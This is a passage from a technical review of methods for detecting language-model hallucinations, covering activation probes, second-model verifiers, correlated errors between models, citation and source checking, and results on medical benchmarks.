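A user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number next to its answer, such as "90% sure". The model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, so answers labelled "90% sure" may not be right 90% of the time. Xue and colleagues note that stated confidence is often inaccurate unless developers give the model extra training. These numbers were also among the weaker detectors in OpenHalDet. An office can test them on answers it has already marked by counting how many of the "90% sure" ones are right.

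P(True) gives the model a question, a proposed answer and two options, A for true and B for false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "A". If the supplier hides token probabilities, an office can ask several times and count the replies instead. The check can expose errors that the model makes when writing an answer but not when reading one. On repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*, P(True) reached 0.68 to 0.75 for trivia but only 0.53 to 0.66 for science questions. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also rate it as true.

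### Probes on the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These are its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of error:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the learned weights and b a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation to each answer, but the office has to run the model itself and normally needs answers that people have marked right or wrong.

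Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid the need for marked answers by training the probe to predict semantic entropy:

1. For each practice question, generate one answer and save the activations at the last token.
2. Draw ten more samples at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Choose a cut-off that splits the entropies into a high group and a low group, so that the values within each group are as similar as possible.
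4. Train a linear probe to predict the group from the saved activations.

Once trained, the probe needs only a single answer. The activations at the end of the question work almost as well, so the probe can flag a question before the model writes anything. In the models' later layers, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. Adding a helpful passage to trivia questions raised Llama 2's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages.

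These probes were worse at finding wrong answers than the ten-sample score they imitate. They use less computing power, but even a probe that imitated the score perfectly would miss self-consistent errors, because the score misses them too.

The probes for invented names and dates by Obeso and colleagues don't have this problem, because their training labels came from web searches. Their best probe includes small trainable additions to the model's own layers, which can change what the model writes. A plain linear probe doesn't change the model, but its AUROC on long answers was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the best probe. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it caught 65% of the fabricated items, compared with 72%. Penalising changes to the model's output during training can limit these side effects, and with this penalty the best probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the smaller Llama model.

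They also used a probe to stop the model mid-answer. Whenever a token's score crossed a threshold, the software replaced the answer with "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama 3.3 attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds improved its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

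### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

A probe can learn shortcuts that work only on its training questions. For example, if a model does badly on one type of question, a probe can score well by recognising that type. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, training probes on a different collection of questions from the test set lowered their AUROC by about 0.06 on self-consistent errors, but only about 0.02 on inconsistent ones.

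Results vary on how well probes work on material unlike their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports near-random results when probes trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, were tested on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents. But the linear probes of Obeso and colleagues scored 0.86 to 0.87 on medical questions absent from their training data, about the same as on familiar material. Those probes were trained on thousands of long answers about many subjects. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long ones.

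Variety in the training data probably explains much of the difference. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some patterns in a model's activations track truth across all subjects, while others track it only within one. A probe trained on one subject can rely on a narrow pattern and fail on others. The paper cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust results.

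The training target also affects how well a probe works on new data. When Kossen and colleagues tested probes on a dataset they had left out of training, semantic entropy probes beat probes trained on correctness by 2 to 11 points of AUROC. The researchers suggest that a model's activations reflect its own uncertainty more directly than they reflect whether an answer is correct. An office can run the same test by training a probe on all but one of its document types and testing it on the one left out.

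### Gradient sensitivity

Liew and colleagues look for repeated errors by disturbing the model slightly. They suggest that a fact that appeared in many contexts during training depends on many overlapping patterns, so a small disturbance changes little. A memorised error depends on few patterns and should be more fragile, even if the model gives it a high probability.

They measure this with gradients. A gradient lists, for each of the model's weights, how much a small change in that weight would change the probability of the answer. The procedure is:

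1. Take the model's answer and pick out the main name in it, such as "Christopher Nolan" in an answer about who directed *Inception*.
2. Compute the gradient g for that name, using only the weights in the model's final block of layers.
3. Add a little random noise to the embeddings of the question and compute the gradient again, as g′.
4. Multiply the length of the original gradient by how far its direction has shifted:

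S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. A gradient of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.98 scores 0.01, which suggests a solid fact. A gradient of length 4 with a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.8.

For the test on stubborn errors, the researchers drew five samples per question and kept only the questions whose samples largely agreed. The table compares AUROCs, and its last column shows the best result among six rival detectors.

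| Model | Questions | Gradient sensitivity | Semantic entropy | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Gradient sensitivity scored highest in every comparison, but its lead was large only on SQuAD. The comparisons did not include a probe trained on answers labelled as correct or incorrect. Semantic entropy would have scored about 0.5 if the samples had agreed completely on every question, so the samples must have varied a little for some of these errors. The results are also less stable than the paper reports. It gives the effect of changing the amount of noise as under 2%, but its own figures for Llama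 2 on SQuAD range from 0.69 to 0.80.

The method is slower than ordinary generation and works only for answers built around a name. Liew and colleagues expect it to flag some rare but true facts, because a model has to memorise those too, but they consider this acceptable caution in high-stakes work. If their explanation is right, the method could also miss popular misconceptions, because these appear in many contexts and could look as solid as facts.

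### A probe on a second model

*Too Consistent to Detect* starts from the observation that different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model's activations may therefore help detect errors that the first model's activations don't reveal.

The method has the second model, called the verifier, read the question and the first model's answer without writing anything. One probe scores the first model's activations and another scores the verifier's. The software combines the two scores:

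score = (1 − λ) × s(first model) + λ × s(verifier)

The researchers chose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, by trying different values on practice questions. When λ is 0.5, probe scores of 0.2 from the first model and 0.8 from the verifier give a combined score of 0.5. The table shows average AUROCs over four models and two question collections.

| Errors | Training questions | First model's probe | Both probes |
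|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | Same collection | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Self-consistent | Other collection | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Inconsistent | Same collection | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Inconsistent | Other collection | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The verifier helped most with self-consistent errors on unfamiliar questions, where an office needs it most. A further test used four verifiers on self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5-7B had made on science questions, for which Qwen's own probe scored 0.83.

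| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

With a large verifier, the first model's probe added almost nothing, and at λ = 1 it had no influence. Most of the gain from a large verifier therefore seems to come from having a more knowledgeable model read the answer, and only a little from combining the two models' signals.

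This helps an office that buys its model as a service, because it can run an open model purely as a reader. Obeso and colleagues found that probes worked nearly as well on other models' text as on their own model's, typically losing 0.02 to 0.04. But all their probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small reader lacks the knowledge to check what a large model writes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also concludes that detection doesn't require the writing model's activations, and its tests included two writing models whose weights are not public. Each probe works with only one reader, so an office that changes its reader must train a new probe.

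### A second model's answer or verdict

An office can also use a second model through text alone. It can put the same question to both models and compare their answers, or show the first model's answer to a judge model and ask whether it is correct. Xue and colleagues found that comparing answers improved detection even when the second model was weaker.

A judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model it checks will approve it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this by using one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. This effect was strongest for models from the same company as the judge. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions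 they had got wrong themselves.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. In *Grounding Probes*, a judge prompt not adapted to Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.42 on that model, worse than guessing. The value of Chauhan's advice to use an independent judge also depends on how independent another model really is.

### How often two models share an error

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the smaller group (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time in the larger group (13% expected by chance). More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

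These percentages don't contradict the 9.6% overlap because they have a different denominator. Kim and colleagues count only cases where both models are wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the first model's repeated errors, including those on questions the second model got right. Suppose the first model gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model also fails on 30 of them, picking the same wrong answer on 60% of those 30. The second model then shares 18 of the first model's 100 errors.

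The 9.6% is also a strict count, because Llama had to give Qwen's wrong answer in every sample. A single answer from Llama would match Qwen's error more often. However, matching errors are more likely on multiple-choice questions than in free text, because there are only a few wrong options and some are tempting.

Newer comparisons also find shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku both failed on the same 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. Both models tended to be confident in those answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on six of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six were marking errors. In another, every model gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per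 gram, presumably because they had all learned that convention from similar texts.

Models' errors appear to overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from a different study.

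Adding more models therefore brings less evidence than the number of votes suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six leading commercial models as judges of which of two responses was better, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.44. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) = 1.9

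Six judges gave about as much information as two. Large panels can also agree strongly on a wrong answer. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) found this in a radiology test with 34 models, although correct majorities tended to be larger than incorrect ones.

The choice of second model matters. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with an open model. But a weaker second model will also reject more correct answers, and the most independent group of judges did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

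*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose a second model from text alone. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used file compression to measure the distance between the models' answers. If two texts share patterns, a compressor can store them together in much less space than separately. After removing the effect of which characters each model used, they compared these distances with the models' shared errors on ten other tests.

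The measure of shared errors was 0 for chance and 1 for the maximum possible overlap, and it accounted for tempting wrong options. It fell from 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 for the most different. It barely changed with differences in meaning between the models' answers (0.141 and 0.139). Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing partners this way improves detection.

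### Consulting the second model only for uncertain cases

Running a second model on every question can be expensive. Xue and colleagues reduce the cost with a two-stage method:

1. Draw ten samples from the first model and compute their average disagreement, which is 1 minus the average strength of entailment between them.
2. If the disagreement is below a low threshold, pass the answer.
3. If it is above a high threshold, flag the answer.
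4. If it is in between, draw ten samples from the second model and measure the disagreement between the two models' samples. Flag the answer if this exceeds a third threshold.

Consulting the second model on every question raised AUROC by at most 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. The table shows what share of questions must go to the second model, here Llama 3 70B, to keep part of that gain.

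| Share of the gain kept | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.5% | 43% | 39.5% |
| 90% | 83% | 70.5% | 65% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72% |

Making between 13.5% and 28% fewer calls to the second model still keeps 95% of the gain. For 1,000 questions like those in Natural Questions, the second model would generate 7,200 samples instead of 10,000. The first model would still generate 10,000, so the total would fall by 14%, from 20,000 to 17,200.

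Sending only some questions to the second model saves more computation when that model is larger. The extra computation, as a multiple of the first model's, is roughly the share of questions sent on times the ratio of the models' sizes. If the first model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, sending on 72% of questions instead of all of them reduces this multiple from 10 to 7.2. Total computation then falls from 11 to 8.2 times the first model's, a saving of about a quarter.

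The method handles self-consistent errors badly. If ten samples agree on a wrong answer, their disagreement is close to zero, so the answer passes at step 2 and the second model never checks it. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement makes a correct answer likely but not certain. Their rule suits an office whose model's errors mostly vary from sample to sample.

An office worried about repeated errors should instead send the second model the answers that *pass* the agreement check, since a person will look at the flagged ones anyway. In the earlier example with 60 repeated and 40 varying errors in 1,000 answers, 772 answers passed and 52 of them were wrong, 48 with repeated errors and four with varying ones. Suppose the second model answers each of the 772 questions once and contradicts the four varying errors, along with 10% of the correct answers by mistake. The number of repeated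 errors it catches then depends on how many of them the two models share.

| Repeated errors shared | Further errors caught | Errors left | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 40% | 33 | 19 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 14 | 38 | 5.5% |

Without the second model, 6.7% of the passed answers were wrong. Adding it produces 72 more false alarms and requires one answer from the second model for each question. An office can estimate how much the two models' errors overlap by running a candidate second model on the repeated errors in its own test set.

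### What to choose

An office that can see only a model's text output should use an agreement score to find errors that vary between samples, then compare the answers that pass with those of another company's model. If the office can run an open model, it can also screen the text with a probe on that model's activations. A model's stated confidence is worth using only if it proves reliable on answers the office has marked itself.

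If the supplier also provides token probabilities, P(True) is the more useful addition for detecting repeated errors, but its results vary so much between subjects that it needs to be tested on the office's own questions. Token probability takes almost no extra computation and can detect some varying errors from a single answer, but a high value doesn't justify skipping the second model.

An office that has the model's weights and several hundred marked answers should train a probe on its own kind of work. A second probe on a larger model from another family is worth adding if the budget allows. If nobody can mark answers, gradient sensitivity is an option for questions whose answers are names. A semantic entropy probe also works without marked answers and takes much less compute to run, but it won't help with repeated errors.

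## Checking claims against outside sources

An outside source can expose an error that a model repeats, because the source's contents don't depend on what the model has learned. In the invented example of Ingrid Solheim, the model named Uppsala in every sample, and a second model might well have agreed. If Lund University's graduation register listed her, it would contradict both models.

This works only if the right evidence exists and the check finds it, which can fail in three ways:

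- No source may exist, as when nobody recorded why a claimant missed an appointment. A missing record is informative only when the register is complete. A court's own list should include every case it has heard, so a case number missing from it is probably invented. A web search that finds nothing shows much less.
- The source may be wrong or out of date. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, found false content even on the website of UCLA Health, a university hospital system.
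- The search may return the wrong passage. A page about a drug's usual dose doesn't settle the dose in pregnancy.

### Looking up references, codes and links

Exact lookup works for anything with a fixed identity, such as a citation, a case number or a drug code. Software splits the item into fields and compares each one with an official record. Suppose a discharge letter lists metformin 500 mg tablets under the code 4471, but the medicines register gives that code to the 850 mg tablet. A check that the code exists would pass this entry, so the software must also compare the strength to catch the error.

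*Hallucination Detector* (2026) checks citations by using a language model to split each one into title, authors, venue and year. It then finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar, an index of over 200 million papers, and scores how well each field matches. *CheckIfExist* (2026) queries Semantic Scholar and two other indexes, CrossRef and OpenAlex.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and sources they could not verify. The rates below come from their counts.

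| Tool | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% |

HalRef flagged real references slightly more often than problematic ones. The false alarms arise partly because the tools misread references in PDFs and partly because the indexes have gaps. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) therefore recommends having a person review references that fail the check rather than rejecting them automatically.

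At Hallucinator's rates, someone checking a list like the South African policy's, with six invented references among 67, would have to look up about 29 references, including about five of the six invented ones. That would save more than half the work. The actual saving might be smaller, because policies also cite laws and government reports that scholarly indexes don't include.

Web links need a different lookup, because a dead link may once have worked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, searched for dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy. By this test, ten commercial systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The researchers call these rates lower bounds, but some may be too high, because a dead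 link to a real page also counts as invented if the archive never saved the page.

Three models then ran the check on their own links and corrected them. Only 0.4% to 1.8% of the links in their final answers were probably invented. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, often because sites had paywalls or blocked automated visits.

### Real sources that don't support the sentence

Suppose a briefing states that home visits reduced hospital readmissions by 30% and cites a real trial. The title, authors and year all match, so the citation passes every lookup. But the trial found that home visits reduced missed appointments by 30% and made no difference to readmissions. A reviewer can catch this error only by comparing the sentence with the text of the paper.

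*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often cited pages support the claims they are cited for in reports by 14 models with web search. Software fetched each cited page, and a judge model decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% supported the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate, at 77%.

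More searching made the citations less accurate. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

The method may overcount failures. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, although the source may relate only to the last one. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions.

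Numbers are particularly easy to misattribute. A report can copy a figure correctly but present a standard deviation as a mean. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested two ways of tracing the numbers in papers by AI research agents: an exact checker that matches words and digits, and Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge. The judge accepted 102 claims, of which 91 were traceable. The exact checker accepted 52 of those 102, of which 51 were traceable. Of the 50 that only the judge accepted, 40 were traceable. An office could accept claims that pass both checks and have a person read the rest.

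### Comparing a claim with a supplied document

If an office has the source, such as a case file, software can test whether the source entails each claim. The sentence "We refused the application on 3 March because payslips were missing" entails "The office refused the application in March". It doesn't entail "The applicant earned too much", although both sentences concern income and a refusal.

MiniCheck is a model built to check whether documents support claims. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists its results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people marked whether documents supported claims. The version with 7 billion parameters had an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the detector catches and the share of supported claims that it passes. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of supported claims, that score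 would mean it caught 75% of unsupported ones. On ExpertQA, the hardest dataset, MiniCheck scored 59.2%, which would mean catching only 38% at the same false alarm rate.

The best detector depends on the material. In *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), MiniCheck beat the rival detector Lynx on news summaries, with F1 scores of 79 and 68, but averaged 68 to Lynx's 77 across all the benchmarks. Neither worked well on answers from coding agents in *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026). MiniCheck caught every wrong answer there, but half of its flags were false alarms. Flagging everything would give the same result if half the answers were wrong.

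Two methods can also disagree about the same claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a service that generates answers from Reddit users' comments. MiniCheck classified 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and a judge model classified 11.0% as unsupported, but only 8.7% failed both checks.

Some errors are hard to find because the evidence is spread over several sentences. One example in *InFi-Check* (2026) is a mistake about whom a pronoun refers to. Suppose a file reads, "Ms Khan's sister came with her. The sister has epilepsy. She takes valproate." A summary that lists valproate among Ms Khan's medicines uses only words from the file, and no single sentence in the file contradicts it.

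### Why similar wording can hide a falsehood

A check that needs less computation compares the embeddings of the answer and its source. Alansari and Luqman describe the assumption behind it, which is that a faithful answer will be close to its source in meaning. However, a false answer can be closer to the source than a faithful one.

Suppose the source reads "Take 5 mg twice a day". The wrong answer "Take 50 mg twice a day" might have a similarity of 0.98 to it, and the correct answer "One 5 mg tablet each morning and evening" might have 0.85. A suspicion score of 1 minus the similarity would then be 0.02 for the wrong answer and 0.15 for the correct one.

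In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) combined embedding similarity with an entailment score and a word-by-word comparison, set the threshold to catch about 95% of unsupported answers, and counted the false alarms.

| Unsupported answers in the test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-3's biographies | 97% | 50% |
| Answers and summaries by six models (RAGTruth) | 95% | 88% |
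| ChatGPT's answers (HaluEval) | 95% | 100% |

A swapped answer responds to a different question, so its embedding is far from the source's. Falsehoods that a model writes about the source stay on topic, so good results on swapped answers are a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use. The biography figure is also uncertain because 92% of those passages contained hallucinations, which left few correct ones for measuring false alarms.

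On the ChatGPT answers, embeddings alone also flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, caught 67% of the unsupported answers with a false alarm rate of 7%. Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag about 78% of the correct answers at that detection rate. A combination of two entailment models did much better than embeddings, catching 93% of the unsupported answers with a false alarm rate of 57%. Sinha counts entailment models among the failures too, and that false alarm rate would still be too high for most offices.

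### Faithful to the document and still false

Comparing a claim with a document tests faithfulness, meaning whether the document supports the claim. A supported claim can still be false if the document is wrong. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs 4.25% as the Bank of Canada's policy rate when the rate in the latest central bank data is 5.00%. Comparing the output with those data exposes the error.

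Suppose the office checks the claim against last year's briefing, which also gives 4.25%. The claim passes the faithfulness test because the briefing entails it, but the claim is false. An up-to-date answer of 5.00% would fail the same test. Reddit Answers has a similar problem, since a claim can exactly match a comment that is wrong.

An office can reduce this risk by recording the date of every document and deciding beforehand which sources take priority. For example, the official text of a law should outrank a leaflet about it.

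### Searching for evidence

If nobody has supplied a document, software can search for one and use a judge model to assess whether the results support the claim. To check a claim about where Ingrid Solheim earned her doctorate, the software might search for her name with "doctoral thesis", find a catalogue entry from Lund, and return "refuted" because the claim named a different university.

An early method, FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), splits a text into claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks each claim with web searches. Later systems are designed to avoid unnecessary work. VeriScore skips opinions and other unverifiable claims, FIRE stops searching once it can reach a verdict, and VeriFastScore handles claims in batches. The newest system, *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), groups related claims so that they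 can share evidence, and searches only when the model is uncertain about a group.

Zheng and colleagues compared these systems on two test sets. The table adds search fees at 2.5 cents per search, the price used in *VEX-Bench* (2026).

| System | Searches per answer | Search fees per answer | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted, by test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | $2.67 | 64%, 66% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | $0.94 | 64%, 48% |
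| FActScore | 35.9 | $0.90 | 57%, 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | $0.48 | 55%, 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | $0.39 | 38%, 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | $0.08 | 42%, 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | – | 69%, 42% |

Even the best systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. On the second test set, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted fewer unsupported claims without searching than SAFE did with over 100 searches, so access to the web doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The acceptance rates may also understate some systems' errors, because a claim that a system overlooked doesn't count as wrongly accepted.

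The answers used to train EAVer contained about 13 claims each. For answers of that length, search fees come to about 20 cents per claim for SAFE and 0.6 cents for EAVer. Running the judge model costs extra. In *VEX-Bench*, search fees made up about two-thirds of the total cost. Checking an article from the cheapest models in that study cost over 20 cents, compared with about 0.1 cents to write it.

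Checking claims against text the software already has is much cheaper. *DEER* (2025) reports a cost of $0.95 per 1,000 claims and an accuracy of 77% on 100 human-marked examples. But 82 of those examples were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 82%. On a second set with planted errors, its accuracy was 88.5%.

### When the search returns the wrong evidence

Huang and colleagues tested search-based checking on chatbot answers about mental health and pregnancy care. Clinicians had already marked the errors in these answers. GPT-5.4 compared each claim with ten passages from a medical collection and labeled it "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or "ambiguous".

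| Verdicts that count as a flag | Detection rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 26% | 56% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 42% | 47% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 56% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues describe this test set as balanced. If about half of its items contain errors, the results in the bottom two rows are no better than guessing.

The retrieved passages seem to be the main weakness. Only 14.5% of passages from the best search method met all five standards, which included covering the right patients and clearly supporting or contradicting the claim. A second judge model rated GPT-5.4's reasoning about the passages as sound in 89% of cases, and its most common error was inferring more than the evidence supported. Giving GPT-5.4 eight times as many tokens for reasoning didn't raise the detection rate. Searching Google instead of the medical collection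 lowered the detection rate to 17%.

Even a relevant passage may need interpretation. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, and the passage gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. For someone who weighs 60 kg, that is 300 to 600 mg, so the amounts are compatible. The judge has to do this conversion and decide whether the passage applies to adults.

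A high detection rate can also mislead. Mistral Small 3, an older and much smaller model, detected more errors than GPT-5.4 (35%), but only 64% of its reasoning was sound. It ignored supporting or conflicting passages in about a fifth of cases, so some of its correct flags were probably luck.

### Rules that a program can check

Some answers follow from written rules, so software can check them by logic. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses a rule for an infusion pump, a device that delivers medicine into the body. If a bolus (a single large dose) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm must sound. As a formula, this becomes:

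(bolus active AND volume > 400) → alarm active

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot what happens at 450 mL during a bolus, and it answers that the alarm stays off. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, can check the answer in two steps:

1. Test whether the rules, the facts and the answer can all be true. Here they can't, so the answer breaks a rule.
2. If they can, test the rules and facts with the opposite of the answer. If that combination is impossible, the rules prove the answer. If it is possible, they leave the question open.

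This rule neither requires nor forbids an alarm at exactly 400 mL. If the answer given is that the alarm stays off, a solver would therefore return "open", whereas a judge model might guess.

*Position* (2026) argues that a solver can certify an answer, while a learned judge can only show that it is probably right. But the solver's certainty applies only to the formulas, which a language model usually writes. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), one model extracts variables and rules from a policy document and translates questions and answers into the same notation. A mistake at either step can make the solver approve a wrong answer.

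Ambiguous rules are especially risky because the model may choose one reading without flagging the ambiguity. "Infused volume" could mean the volume of this bolus or the total for the day. The infusion-pump system therefore screens each requirement for ambiguity before translating it. *DeonticBench* (2026) translates statutes into programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. A program can run without errors and still give the wrong legal answer, so people check that it includes every relevant condition and keeps the facts of the case unchanged.

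Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service of this kind. AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025), but there seems to be no independent test of that figure. The figure is for correct responses, so it doesn't show how many wrong ones the service catches. When AWS announced the tool in 2024, experts told ITPro that it would not solve the whole problem (*AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*). Customers also have to create and test their own rules (*Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, AWS, 2025).

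Formal rules work best for eligibility, deadlines and dose limits. A solver can prove that an applicant with a stated income qualifies for a benefit, but someone still has to check the income against a payslip.

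## Results in medicine and law

The scores reported so far for most detectors come from tests on trivia, general knowledge or school subjects. Results on professional material are more mixed. Semantic entropy does about as well on one set of medical exam questions as on trivia, but on endoscopy images it is no better than guessing.

### Endoscopy images

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors on 4,392 questions about 366 endoscopy images, which doctors take inside the gut with a camera on a flexible tube. Five open models that accept both images and text answered the questions. GREEN, a model built to score radiology reports, then compared each answer with one that experts had verified. Any answer with less than a perfect score counted as a hallucination, and by this standard the models' hallucination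 rates ranged from 44% to 77%.

The table shows six of the nine detectors.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC by model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | Ten samples | 0.37 to 0.55 | 0.46 |
| VASE | Samples for the original image and slightly altered copies | 0.40 to 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples and their probabilities | 0.39 to 0.58 | 0.49 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment variant | Ten samples | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.56 |
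| Entropy at the least certain token | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.55 to 0.81 | 0.66 |
| ReXTrust | A probe trained on the model's activations | 0.80 to 0.93 | 0.89 |

A medical model called Lingshu-32B received an image of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins. It answered "colon" in eight of ten samples and "cecum" in the other two. SelfCheckGPT, which measures how far the samples contradict the answer, gave "colon" a score of 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the wrong answer looked reliable. Even if the entailment model had scored both "cecum" samples as complete contradictions, the average over ten samples would have been only 0.2. A rule that flags any disagreement among the samples would have caught this error.

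Lawal and colleagues blame the poor results of agreement scores on errors like this one, which a model repeats in most of its samples. But by their count, only 8.9% of the wrong answers had an agreement of 0.8 or more across samples, and even for Lingshu, the worst case, the share was 20.4%. Most errors therefore varied across samples, and agreement scores should have caught many of them. The scores may have done poorly because correct answers varied just as much, or because GREEN, used here outside radiology, marked many answers wrongly.

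There are also reasons to be cautious about ReXTrust's lead. The researchers trained it on up to 2,400 answers per model from the same collection, again with labels from GREEN, so it may have learned GREEN's systematic errors as well as signs of real errors in the answers. Each image came with the same 12 questions, and the probe could also have learned which questions a model usually gets wrong. The researchers expect acceptable precision at a detection rate of 80%, but they didn't measure precision or false alarms at any threshold.

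### Radiology images

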